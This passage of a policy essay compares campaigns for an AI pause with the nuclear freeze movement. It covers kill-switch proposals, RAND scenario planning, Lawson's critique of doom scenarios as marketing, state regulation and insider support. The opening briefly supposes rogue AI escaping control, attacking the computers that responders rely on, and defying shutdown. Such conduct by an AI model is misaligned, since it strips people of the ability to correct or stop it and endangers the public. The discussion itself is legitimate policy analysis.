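Loss of control over AI much more powerful than people is closer to a full nuclear war. The people who would have to respond depend on the same computers that the AI could attack. Some members of Congress want to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI. But Curi reports that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems, and that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can stop rogue AI. Relying on defensive AI resembles relying on Reagan's missile shield, since both require citizens only to trust that the engineers will succeed.

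Campaigners who say "there is no response" about AI in general would therefore be wrong about the disaster that companies think most likely. The claim is more defensible if it is limited to loss of control, but it rests on an argument about what a more capable system could do. Nobody has supported it with a calculation like the one the physicians made about burn beds.

In *The Day After 2*, a response to Curi's report, Lawson (2026) argues that the whole exercise repeats an old pattern. For thirty years, he argues, people in cybersecurity policy have treated catastrophe as inevitable, assumed that the public will panic, and predicted that Washington will act only afterwards. RAND, a research organization, made "the day after" an official planning method in the 1990s. In a RAND scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbors. Lawson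 points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. RAND has since applied the method to AI, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes exercises about a robot insurgency.

Lawson accepts that planning is useful but objects that a company's disaster scenario is also marketing aimed at Congress. In an earlier article, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), he argued that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s and could do so again.

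He is right about the record of these predictions, and *The Day After* supports his doubts about panic, since the hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. He is less careful about the film's effect on Reagan, who didn't credit it in his diary with changing his views. Past false alarms are also weaker evidence if the technology has changed, and the Hugging Face hack suggests it has, since OpenAI's models reportedly did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

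The physicians could describe the aftermath of a nuclear war without anyone suspecting that they would profit from the description. AI companies can't describe an AI catastrophe without raising that suspicion, and campaigners who borrow the companies' scenarios will share their credibility problem. Defensive work also risks giving false reassurance, as fallout shelters did. People who hear that hospitals and banks are preparing may conclude that the danger is being managed, even if the preparations would do nothing against a loss of control over AI.

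### Where AI campaigners have more power

Some differences favor an AI pause. In Gan's model, a pause is hard to police because computing power keeps growing. If enough towns refused data centers, that growth would slow, so local votes can make an international agreement slightly easier to keep, even when the voters care only about noise and electric bills.

States also have power over AI companies that they never had over the Pentagon, so a campaigner can tell a volunteer that her own legislature can bind a company. When Congress declined to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump tried to impose the same rule by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The effort suggests that opponents of state AI laws expect them to matter.

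Public anger has already had some effect on the president. By March 2026, with the midterms approaching, he was accepting some regulation on child safety and electricity prices, though his goal was still American dominance in AI. Like Reagan's softer language, such concessions can satisfy many supporters before the main demand has made any progress, and these didn't address the danger of catastrophe.

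Party loyalty has been less of an obstacle to AI warnings so far. Few Americans in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported thought either party was better at handling AI, and worry about its speed crossed party lines. The freeze lost its cross-party appeal when it became attached to Mondale.

The most unusual advantage AI campaigners have over the freeze movement is support from insiders. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* include Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Several executives have endorsed slowing the technology for safety reasons, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). By contrast, the administration that ran the nuclear arsenal fought the freeze. Some of the people in charge of AI say they want what the campaigners are asking for, on condition that their rivals stop too. The letter describes companies and countries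 under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and a campaign for a joint halt can offer them a way out. Campaigners will find out how firm this support is when a government proposes a rule that would cost the companies money.
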